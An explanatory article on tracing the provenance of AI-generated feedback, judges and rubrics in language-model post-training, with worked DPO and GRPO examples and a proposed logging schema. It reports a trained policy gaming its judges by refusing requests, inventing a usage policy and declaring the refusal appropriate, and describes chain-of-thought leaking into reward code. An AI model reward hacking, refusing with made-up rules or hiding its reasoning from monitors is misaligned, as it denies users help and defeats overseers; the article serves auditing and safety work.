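# Provenance of AI-generated feedback, rubrics and constitutions in post-training

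## How AI feedback trains a model, and what changes when it replaces human raters

Developers build a large language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. It can then continue a document but won't reliably answer a question. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers give it example answers to imitate, and scores or comparisons that mark some answers as better than others. People once supplied most of this material, but other language models now supply much of it. The *provenance*, or lineage, of AI-generated feedback is the chain of models, prompts and documents behind it.

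When a finished model misbehaves, the right fix depends on where the behavior came from. If the model flatters its users, for example, a *judge* (a language model prompted to score or compare answers) may have given flattering answers high marks. Or a written criterion may have rewarded warmth, or the model may have learned flattery from example answers that another model wrote.

### How feedback changes the weights

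The model being trained is the *policy*, and an answer it produces during training is a *rollout*. A *training signal* is anything that changes the policy's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The developer takes a prompt and a good answer, and adjusts the weights so that each token of the answer becomes more probable given the tokens before it. The training signal is the text itself, so the obvious thing to record is who or what wrote it. But a scorer can also affect which text is used. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rejection sampling, in which the developer samples perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, scores them all, and fine-tunes only on the best. The selected answers look like any other set of examples, so nothing in the data shows that a scorer picked them unless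 someone kept the scores and the rejected answers.

Preference training starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the older method before proposing a replacement. In the older method, the developer first trains a *reward model* on the pairs to give each answer a score $r$. This training assumes that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty, weighted by a constant $\beta$, for drifting away from a fixed reference model, usually the fine-tuned model that the policy started as.

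Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. The ideal policy for the objective just described multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, up to a normalizing constant. Solving that equation for $r$ gives a reward written purely in terms of the two models, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. What remains is the implicit reward:

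$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the training loss is $-\log\sigma(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l))$. The two models start out identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training with $\beta = 0.1$ doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the implicit rewards become about +0.07 and −0.07 and the loss falls to 0.63.

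Two features of this loss matter for tracing. First, the loss uses only the judge's label, so a pair the judge rated nearly equal counts the same as one it rated far apart. Second, the update gives a pair more weight when the policy's current ranking of the two answers disagrees with the label. A pair the judge labeled backwards will therefore tend to have a large effect on the update.

In reinforcement learning the policy writes its own answers and something else scores them. Much current work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy produces a group of $G$ rollouts, each rollout gets a reward $R_i$, and the algorithm turns rewards into *advantages* by comparing each one with its own group:

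$$A_i = \frac{R_i - m}{s}$$

Here $m$ is the average of the group's $G$ rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread.

The update raises the probability of every token in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it when the advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability too far at once. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese open-weight model, gives limits of a 20% decrease and a 28% increase.

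This worked example uses invented scores for four rollouts. Judges A and B agree on every rollout except rollout 3, which flatters the user. The standard deviation formula divides by the number of rollouts, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025).

| Rollout | Score from A | Advantage | Score from B | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (accurate) | 7 | +1.41 | 7 | +0.90 |
| 2 (adequate) | 5 | 0 | 5 | −0.30 |
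| 3 (adequate, flattering) | 5 | 0 | 7 | +0.90 |
| 4 (wrong) | 3 | −1.41 | 3 | −1.51 |

Both judges give rollout 2 a score of 5. The update doesn't change how likely that rollout is under judge A, but makes it less likely under judge B, because B gave a different rollout two more points than A did. So an investigator needs the scores of the whole group to explain an update, not just one stored score.

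Dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of 5, 5, 5 and 5.1 exactly the same advantages as scores of 0, 0, 0 and 10. When rollouts are otherwise tied, a slight but consistent bias in the judge therefore moves the policy as strongly as a real difference in quality would. A training run also contains many groups. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports 128 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each, or 2,048 scored answers. At that rate, 500 steps use more than a million scores.

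### Three jobs that a model can take over

A model can replace a person in labeling preferences (or scoring rollouts, effectively the same job), writing the criteria, and writing the answers being compared. Anthropic's first experiment of this kind used a model for two of these three tasks.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The model then criticized its own answer against a principle drawn at random from a short list, the constitution, and rewrote the answer, often several times. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on the final rewrites to produce a new model. In the second stage, this model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model picked the better one according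 to a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

People still wrote the criteria, about ten principles that Bai and colleagues describe as chosen in a fairly ad hoc way, and people still labeled helpfulness. The reward model therefore learned from both crowdworkers and an AI, but it output a single number. No one could separate the two influences on that number without the labels used to train the model.

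That work left open whether AI labels were as good as human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared the two at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback; RLAIF uses AI feedback instead.) Their labeler, a large PaLM 2 model, received instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then a text with two candidate responses. The researchers used the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens "1" and "2" as a soft label, rather than asking for a verdict in prose. The labeler's choice depended partly on which response came first, a bias that was worse in smaller models, so they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

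Human evaluators then preferred the RLAIF policy to a fine-tuned baseline 71% of the time on summarization and 63% on helpful dialogue, compared with 73% and 64% for the RLHF policy. Neither difference between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant, and when evaluators compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often. On harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels, which probably helped the method spread as much as the win rates did.

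They also tried *direct* RLAIF, which removes the reward model. The judge rates each rollout from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. On summarization, evaluators preferred the result to ordinary RLAIF with a same-size labeler 60% of the time. Direct scoring also shortens the reward's lineage to the judge and its prompt, so a strange reward can no longer come from the way a reward model generalized from the judge's labels.

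### How common each practice is now

No census shows how much post-training feedback comes from humans and how much from AI. The best evidence comes from developers who publish their recipes, which leaves out much of what the largest closed labs do. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) states that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and that there is little transparency about the process. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, group human and AI feedback together as the predominant approach for tasks whose answers a program cannot check. These claims are compatible, but neither paper gives the proportion of feedback that comes from each source.

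Published recipes show a clear shift toward using judges for scoring. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the conventional method for open-ended questions, a reward model trained on preference data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops reward models that output only a score. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself judges answers using rubrics (written lists of criteria), and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. The report mentions only a "minimal set" of human annotations. *GLM-5* combines fixed rules, trained reward models and generative judges. *Nemotron 3 Nano* also uses a generative model to score answers, but trains it largely on human preferences from two existing collections. People therefore still contribute to these pipelines, in some cases by supplying the preferences used to train the judge.

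Elsewhere, many human raters still rate answers directly. An investigation by Cox (2026) for the news site 404 Media, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, found that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating and critiquing candidate replies. Anthropic confirmed to the site that it also uses human review.

Model-written criteria are newer, and the evidence for them comes mostly from research papers. In *RankBuffer* (2026), the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads a query with seven answers ranked from best to worst, then writes three to five criteria with weights from 1 to 5. The criteria stay fixed for the whole run. They depend on the ranking, so its source also needs to be recorded. *Rubricon* (2026) trains one 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 health prompts under rubrics from two different automatic generators, with the rest of the recipe unchanged, and grades the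 results on 500 further prompts with expert-written rubrics. This is a sensible check because a model graded on the same machine-written criteria it trained on would score well even if those criteria were poor.

Other methods change the criteria as they go. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists several that generate rubrics during training from the policy's own outputs. According to *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), the motive is that a static critic can become misaligned as the policy improves. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), the judge generates its own principles for each query before scoring, so there is no list of criteria beforehand. These papers suggest that automatic rubrics were routine in research by 2026, but it is harder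 to establish how much production training relies on them.

In the early days of RLHF, the policy wrote both answers in each pair and people chose between them. Now other models write the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, takes chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. These pairs need no judge, because the label depends on which model wrote the answer. Tracing one of Olmo 3's habits to these pairs therefore requires the names of the two Qwen models rather than a judge's prompt. GLM-5's developers deliberately kept some human writing in the mix because they had observed that training only on model-written answers makes prose more verbose and formulaic.

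### What an auditor needs to know about a rater and about a judge

A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats the switch from human to AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer to another with the probability that an AI does. It then examines how well the AI's preferences match human judgment and how their bias carries into what the policy learns. An auditor has the same two questions, but the records that help answer them differ considerably between human and AI raters.

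When people provide the feedback, it matters who they are. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a voluntary, anonymous survey that 21 of its labelers completed. The respondents came from a range of backgrounds but were more likely to be white and American. Each labeler had a separate profile on a purpose-built website, which fed a central database.

What the raters were told also matters. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI screened labelers with a test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Those answers were also instructions, but a copy of the official guide would not include them. Labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

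The labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had skipped the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, and researchers in the earlier summarization project agreed 73% of the time. When competent people disagree on more than a quarter of comparisons, an auditor can learn little from a single label and has to look at many. But Bai and colleagues wrote that human labels often stay private, and that even if tens of thousands of them were public, nobody could summarize their combined effect.

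An AI judge is easier to audit than a human rater. Its instructions are a finite text that an auditor can read in full. If the developer kept the weights, the auditor can also rerun the judge on the same rollout, swap the order of two answers, or delete a sentence from the prompt, and see whether the verdict changes. An auditor can't run these tests on a contractor who left two years ago. A rerun may not reproduce the original score, because some judges are sampled with randomness. Liu and colleagues, for instance, used a temperature of 0.7. At that setting, a judge that reasons before scoring can reason differently each time and reach a different score. But an auditor can repeat the run fifty times and get a distribution of scores.

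The trouble is that a judge's mistakes don't cancel. Suppose $n$ raters score the same kind of answer, each with error variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two raters have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If raters are independent, the correlation between their errors, $\rho$, is zero, and the error of their average rating approaches zero as the number of raters $n$ grows. If $\rho = 0.1$, the typical error of the average never falls below about a third of one rater's error, however many raters the developer hires. A single judge that overrates a certain kind of answer does so every time, which puts $\rho$ close to 1, so collecting more labels from it barely reduces the error.

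*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor who has worked on models for several companies and who either picks answers at random or deliberately picks the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating as well. That is probably right, but if a single AI judge replaced the human raters and chose answers the same way, there would be no other ratings to dilute its bad ones.

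Human errors can also be correlated. Crowdworkers for an earlier Anthropic assistant rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and Bai and colleagues say this is why the assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. Shared instructions and backgrounds push the error correlation $\rho$ above zero for human raters, but with a single AI judge $\rho$ starts near its maximum.

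The best evidence on how far a shared error can spread comes from an experiment by Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale. They used a strong model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller judges on its scores, some of which reasoned before scoring. They then used each smaller judge to train policies with GRPO, and graded the results with the gold-standard judge. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges kept earning higher rewards from those judges while their gold-standard grades eventually fell, which is the usual pattern of reward hacking.

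Policies trained under the reasoning judges got excellent grades from the gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b. When the researchers read the answers, they found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and append an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The judges' prompt already contained a rule against answers written to game the score. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the default judge of the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where the Llama model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The trick's success on gpt-oss-120b is less surprising, because the small judge used in training had learned from it. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, so its failure is better evidence of a weakness that judges share. However, both of these judges come from OpenAI, and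 a judge from another company might have been harder to fool.

The experiment also weakens the case for measuring a judge's quality by agreement. After fine-tuning, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges differed much less in how often they matched the gold standard on a fixed test set, yet they produced very different policies. Agreement on ordinary answers is a fair summary of a human rater, but it is less suited to a judge used in training, because each update moves the policy away from ordinary answers and toward whatever the judge overrates. An auditor can learn little about a judge from its agreement figure alone, and would learn more from the rollouts it scored highest.

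Finally, a judge can change without anyone noticing. A developer who calls a judge over the internet relies on another company to keep the same model behind the same name. Even a deliberate and apparently harmless upgrade can affect results. *Olmo 3* reports that moving from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 as the judge, together with a newer set of answer-writing models, brought no gain and hurt performance relative to the older dataset. The developers changed both things at once, so the result can't be attributed to the judge. In *DeepSeek-V4* the judge changes by design, because judge and policy are one network and training updates both roles. The judge in such a run is a series of checkpoints, so a score means little unless the reader knows which checkpoint gave it.

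### Human raters who use AI

All of this assumes an auditor can tell which labels came from people. In September 2026 Cox reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost the work because they used AI to do it. The projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. One contractor said people used AI "all the time" and that, in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors, said its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

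Anonymous accounts like these can't establish how common the practice is, but the internal instructions show how hard it is to police. Contractors who review other contractors' work may not use AI-detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable. They look for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously quick work, and they must not tell the people under review what gave them away. Any AI-generated work they miss enters the dataset as human judgment.

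A label that a human rater got from a chatbot is harder to trace than one from an acknowledged AI judge. Nobody recorded which model produced it or what the rater typed, so there is nothing to rerun. Such labels also make agreement between raters an unreliable check on their work, because two raters who paste the same pair of answers into the same chatbot will mostly agree, which raises the agreement rate.

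## Recording each judgment: the judge model, its prompt and the training step

An acknowledged AI judge's judgments can be fully documented, but only if the training code saves the details during the run. The details saved for one judgment are a *feedback record*, which should let an investigator explain a score and find the weight update that used it.

| Field | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
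| Judge version | Which exact weights gave the score? |
| Rendered prompt | What instructions did the judge receive, after the code filled in the template? |
| Material shown | Which parts of the rollout, and which reference texts, could affect the score? |
| Sampling settings | How much would the score vary on a rerun? |
| Answer order | Could an answer's position explain its score? |
| Raw output | What reasons did the judge give? |
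| Parsed score | What number did the code extract from the reply? |
| Failures and fallbacks | Did the judge give this score at all? |
| Rollout text | What did the policy write, and would another judge agree about it? |
| Policy checkpoint | Which version of the policy wrote it? |
| Training step | Which update used the score? |
| Final reward | What number reached the training algorithm? |

Most of these values are already in memory when the judge runs. Prime Intellect's *Verifiers* is an open-source library for building reinforcement learning environments, each of which combines tasks, the software that runs the model on them, and a reward function or rubric. Its *judge rubric* documentation lists the judge's model identifier, prompt template, sampling arguments and parser among the objects available to any reward function. A developer could log them with a few lines of code. The log would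 also need the rendered prompt, because the template is the same for every question and answer.

The library also caches the judge's replies by prompt to avoid repeat calls, so a log of calls to the judge would have fewer entries than the run had judgments. It is safer to record each score when the code passes it to the trainer, and to mark the scores that came from the cache.

Caching judgments can also introduce errors. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge sees an image, the user's question and the response, but the cache that reuses its judgments across training steps is keyed only by image and response. If two questions about the same image both drew the response "no", the second would receive the first one's judgment, even if "no" was right for only one of them.

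### Which judge gave the score

A model's name often doesn't identify its weights. Liu and colleagues, whose reasoning judges produced the policy that invented usage rules, trained two judges from Qwen3-4B that would both fit the label "Qwen3-4B reasoning judge". The first learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning before reinforcement learning, while the second had only reinforcement learning. Their agreement with the gold standard on a fixed test set was almost the same, at 85.9 and 85.1, where 100 is perfect. However, only policies trained with the first judge received high grades from the gold standard, while those trained with the second hacked the reward.

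A record should include the judge's reasoning setting as well as its weights, because the length of a judge's reasoning also affects the policies trained under it. The same researchers trained three judges from Qwen3-8B to reason briefly, moderately or at length, averaging 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Policies trained under the brief reasoner hacked the reward more severely than those trained under the moderate one, and neither judge matched the results of the longest reasoner.

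A developer that holds the judge's weights can identify the model by a checksum of the weight files. When the judge runs behind another company's interface, a dated version name is usually the best identifier available, and companies differ in how carefully they provide one. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5 as their Arena-Hard judge because GPT-4.1's clearer versioning made results more reproducible.

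A change of judge can also change a conclusion. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) compares two models on 30 test cases, first with a Claude Haiku judge and then with a stronger Claude Sonnet judge reading the same responses. Under the first judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 led by 0.10 on one measure, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.19. Under the second, the difference was −0.02, and the two models could not be told apart. The original lead was already fragile. The researchers could test it with a second judge only because they still had the responses. A developer who swaps judges halfway through a run can make the same comparison by scoring one batch of stored rollouts with both judges. Without that overlap, a jump in the average reward could come from the new judge or from a better policy.

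### Judges related to the models that wrote the training data

The judge's identity also matters because the judge may be related to the *teacher*, the model whose outputs trained the model under evaluation (the student). In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of three such relationships: the judge and teacher can be the same model, one can be derived from the other by fine-tuning or by training on its outputs, or both can belong to one family, such as two sizes of GPT.

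In the main experiment, three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two student models on each set of answers. They started from versions that had only been pretrained, so that no earlier teacher could influence the results. Then the three teachers compared pairs of students and judged which student in each pair answered better on two public benchmarks.

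Their leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the rate it gets from the other student's teacher. If $W_{\text{own}}$ and $W_{\text{other}}$ are those two rates, the calculation for one student simplifies to

$$\frac{W_{\text{own}} - W_{\text{other}}}{W_{\text{own}} + W_{\text{other}}}$$

and the reported score averages this over both students in the pair. A student that wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other would score 20%.

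Averaged over the two benchmarks, the GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 24% with Mistral 7B as the student and 28% with Qwen 2.5 14B. The Llama and Gemini pair scored 16% and 22%. The GPT-4o and Llama pair scored close to zero with both students. A score near zero doesn't rule out bias, because the measure only captures disagreement between two judges. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both overrate the same style, the score will still be zero.

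Li and colleagues also found that leakage grew with the share of synthetic data in the training mix. An auditor therefore needs to know which teachers supplied the data and how much came from each.

Later work finds similar favoritism in other settings, though its cause is harder to establish. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight unlabeled answers to medical questions. Judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families ranked the same answers. Seven of the eight judges still favored their own answers after the researchers removed the five grading criteria, which suggests that the preference doesn't come only from criteria that reward a particular house style. Because the 1.27-position gap includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, it doesn't show how much judges favor other models from their family.

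Another difficulty is that a judge may prefer answers from models in its own family because those answers are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several attempts to adjust for quality. It also logs the probability each judge assigns to each answer's text, to test whether familiarity explains some of this preference. Training code could store the same probability wherever the judge's interface provides it.

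These experiments all measure bias in evaluation. During training, the same bias would affect the reward, and the policy could learn to write more like models in the judge's family. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares judges built from the student's own model with judges from another family. According to its subtitle, traits travel through a judge's scores. If a record named the judge but not the models it was derived from, an auditor could not check whether the judge was built from the student's own model or came from another family.

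### What the judge saw

Small changes to a judge's instructions can change its score. In *PRISM*, Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rate a one-sentence summary of a football article from 1 to 10, and it gave a 6. When they added one sentence telling it to weight coverage of the article's important content more heavily than usual, the score fell to 5. Changing "more heavily" to "less heavily" raised the score to 7. The article and summary stayed the same. If a system message contained such a sentence and the log kept only the main template, nobody could later explain the difference in scores.

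The reply format requested from the judge can also affect what the policy learns. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small models on medical and scientific questions and varied only how the judge replied. Asking for the verdict first, then the critique, gave the highest average test score in 12 of 16 comparisons. The more common order, critique first, did so in three. Many gaps were about as small as the variation between repeated runs, but some were larger. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, one policy's score on a science test rose from 0.302 to 0.346.

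When a judge sees several answers at once, the record should include their order. Yamamoto and Kuroki had a judge score 16 summaries of the same article in a single call. The correlation between its rankings and expert rankings was 0.587 with one ordering and 0.647 after averaging over eight orderings. Scoring each summary separately did about as well as averaging over eight orderings, so a log of separate calls can omit the order.

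Some training setups deliberately give the judge more information than the policy. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the policy answers from the question alone, while the judge also gets a rubric and a passage from the source document. The record needs to include that passage, even though it was never in the policy's input, because an investigator who reran the judge without it would not be repeating the original evaluation.

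Judges and other graders can also be given information by accident. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that a technical error had given reward code access to chains of thought, the private reasoning a model writes before answering, in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved operating computers through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. Developers read this reasoning to catch misbehavior, and a model whose reasoning influences its reward can learn to leave out signs of misbehavior. Anthropic was uncertain how much the error had changed the final model but thought it plausible that it had some effect on opaque reasoning or secret-keeping. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

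Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that the error went unnoticed across several models, and that an earlier error had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic later revised its figures. Its August 2026 risk report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, estimates that leakage affected 5.1% of the episodes used to train Mythos Preview and 2.7% of those used for the later Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company added that it had previously believed almost all the leaks were fixed, but then found more.

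Anthropic was writing about reward code in general, but the same record would also help with AI judges. A configuration file describes what a grader is supposed to receive. If the record also contains the exact text the grader received, an engineer can search every episode for the markers that enclose private reasoning and count how often that reasoning leaked to the grader.

### From the judge's reply to a score

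A judge's plain-text reply may not contain the score that training used. Liu and colleagues, for example, used a probability-weighted average of the possible scores, as in direct RLAIF. If a judge gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, it will probably write "7", but the reward is 7.4. An auditor needs the probabilities to reproduce that number. The auditor also needs the sampling settings, which for these judges included the temperature and limits on which tokens they could choose.

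A judge's written reasons are useful even when they don't affect the reward. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) requires each of its three judges to justify its verdict. During development, the justifications helped the researchers notice that the answer key lacked some valid answers, such as a correct synonym that many models kept giving. With only true-or-false verdicts, these gaps in the key would have looked like errors by the models.

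Records need a separate field for judge failures, because training code often turns them into ordinary-looking numbers. Nvidia's documentation page *nemo_gym.judge* describes one careful approach, from a toolkit for reinforcement learning environments. If a call to the judge fails, because of a timeout for example, the software tags the result as a judge failure, gives it a reward of 0.0, excludes it from metrics and sends it to a separate file, from which the developer can retry it. But if the judge replies and the software can't parse the reply, it counts as a wrong answer. That rule makes sense with a reliable judge. Liu and colleagues found that their reasoning judges produced badly formatted output 5–10% of the time before reinforcement learning reduced the rate to under 1%. With the earlier judges, the rule would have penalized many rollouts for the judge's own mistakes.

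Such a penalty can be large. Suppose four rollouts are equally good, but the judge gives three of them a 7 and fails to score the fourth, which gets a 0. Under the group-relative formula, the fourth has an advantage of −1.73, the lowest possible in a group of four, and the others have +0.58. Training would then push the policy away from a good answer. *Learning What to Change* (2026) avoids this by excluding episodes with runtime errors from the update.

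Excluding responses with missing scores skews the data if the failures aren't random. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) asked judges for seven scores on each of 1,200 responses from a dental coaching system. Gemma 4 31B failed to return 1.6% of its scores, which left 10.4% of the responses without at least one score. The missing scores were concentrated in longer prompts, and rerunning the locally hosted judges at temperature 0 reproduced the same gaps. A training run that dropped every response with a missing score would lose long examples more often than short ones.

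Judges can also refuse to score. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that a Claude judge refused to grade two of six safety questions, whatever the candidate had answered. The average for that category was therefore based on only four questions, which the original report did not mention. A simple remedy is to add a column recording how each verdict was reached. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* has such a column, which distinguishes pattern matching, the ordinary judges, a fallback judge and unscored rows.

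### From the score to the weight update

The judge's score is often only one ingredient of the reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking* uses

$$r = 0.5\,b + 1.0\,k + 0.5\,g + \text{reg}$$

where $b$ scores the response's behavior, $k$ checks for keywords, $g$ is the judge's view of whether the image supports the response, and the last term is a regularizer. The judge chooses among three labels, which the code converts to +2.0, +0.5 and −2.0. Refusals skip the judge and get 0.0 for this term, so a refusal earns a full point more from it than an answer the judge calls ungrounded. An auditor who found a policy refusing too often could read every judge reply and miss this, because the advantage comes from the conversion and the judge never saw the refusals.

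A final reward of zero is particularly ambiguous. *Learning What to Change* normally gives 30% of the weight to a judge and 70% to automatic checks, but a critical violation sets the whole reward to zero without calling the judge. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) adds up criteria weighted by severity, subtracts penalties and raises any negative total to zero, so a slightly bad answer and a terrible one can both receive zero. To tell these cases apart, the record needs each component, its weight and any rule that overrode the sum. It also needs an identifier for the exact rubric text, since rubrics can change during a project.

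The weight matters in supervised training too. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic describes a dataset meant to teach a model to report bad behavior that developers had written into the start of a conversation. Because of a bug, every assistant turn received a weight of 1, including those containing the bad behavior, so the model learned both to behave badly and to report it. Anthropic found the bug and restarted training from a point before it used that dataset. The bug did not change the text of the examples, so only a record of the weights would have revealed it.

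The step number then links the reward to a change in the policy. When policies were trained with Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges, their gold-standard grades rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then climbed much faster, apparently because the policies had learned an effective trick. With step numbers, an investigator can pull the rollouts from just before the climb and look for the first examples that earned unusually high scores. If the rollouts were unordered, the investigator could still see the trick but couldn't trace its origin.

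The policy checkpoint needs a separate field because the policy may change between generating a rollout and training on it. Liu and colleagues collected batches of 1,024 and trained on them in portions of 256, so the policy had already changed three times before it trained on the last portion of each batch. The delay can be longer in systems that generate rollouts while training continues.

Finally, saving the rollout text lets an investigator check the judge's scores by another method, such as running the code. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compares a base Qwen 2.5 7B model with fine-tuned versions on programming problems. Nearly all of the base model's programs were syntactically valid, but only 33% of those from one fine-tuned version were. The judge's headline score, which counts a problem as solved if the judge approves any of 128 attempts, fell only from 97.2% to 96.4%,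 so a log of the judge's scores alone would have shown almost no change. Running the programs instead gave scores of 44% and 28%.

### Storage, and what sampling misses

All this text can fit on one ordinary hard drive. A hypothetical run with 1,000 steps, 512 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt produces 8.19 million judgments. At 8 kilobytes per record, enough for a short question, an answer and a page of reasoning, the log takes up about 66 gigabytes. If the judge scores ten criteria in separate calls and every record repeats the full prompt, the log takes up about 660 gigabytes.

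Much of the larger figure comes from repeated text. If 6 of the 8 kilobytes are the same in all ten calls, storing that part once per rollout reduces the total to about 213 gigabytes. Each record can then point to the shared text by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. This works only if the text itself is kept, because a hash can be used to check a prompt but not to reconstruct it.

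Longer tasks need more storage. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Mini judges each rubric criterion in a separate call, and responses can be up to 65,536 tokens long. At about four bytes per token, a response of that length takes up about 260 kilobytes, over thirty times the size of the whole record in the invented run. Pairwise judging also multiplies the number of records, since comparing eight rollouts with one another takes at least 28 comparisons. Storage is still likely to be a small part of the total cost. Liu and colleagues' longest runs with reasoning judges used eight GPU nodes for around 120 hours, and four of those nodes only hosted the judge.

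A developer could save space by logging a random sample of judgments, which would work well for detecting widespread faults. In the invented run, an error affecting 0.2% of judgments would affect about 16,000 of them. A 1% sample would contain roughly 160 of those, enough for someone reviewing the sample to notice the error.

But a log that keeps only a sample of prompts can miss a narrow fault in the judge. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 reinforcement learning experiments in which models learned to answer factual questions or abstain. When a judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, the policy later refused 98% of new questions of that kind. Overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal the loss. If those twelve answers belonged to twelve different prompts, a log that kept 1% of prompts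 would miss all of them 89% of the time. A log that kept 10% would usually include at least one, but it would include three or more, the fewest that might look like a pattern, only about 11% of the time.

Yue and Vance's result is a strong argument for full logging wherever a developer can afford it. Anthropic's August risk report describes a similar plan to keep logs of all critical AI development activities and have AI analyze them. Where storing all the full text costs too much, a reasonable compromise is to keep the small fields (scores, versions, step numbers and failure flags) for every judgment, and the full text for every failure and a sample of prompts. At 200 bytes per judgment, the small fields would take up under 2 gigabytes in the invented run. The sample should contain complete groups of rollouts, because advantages are relative to the group.

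## Recording rubrics: who or what wrote them, and every edit

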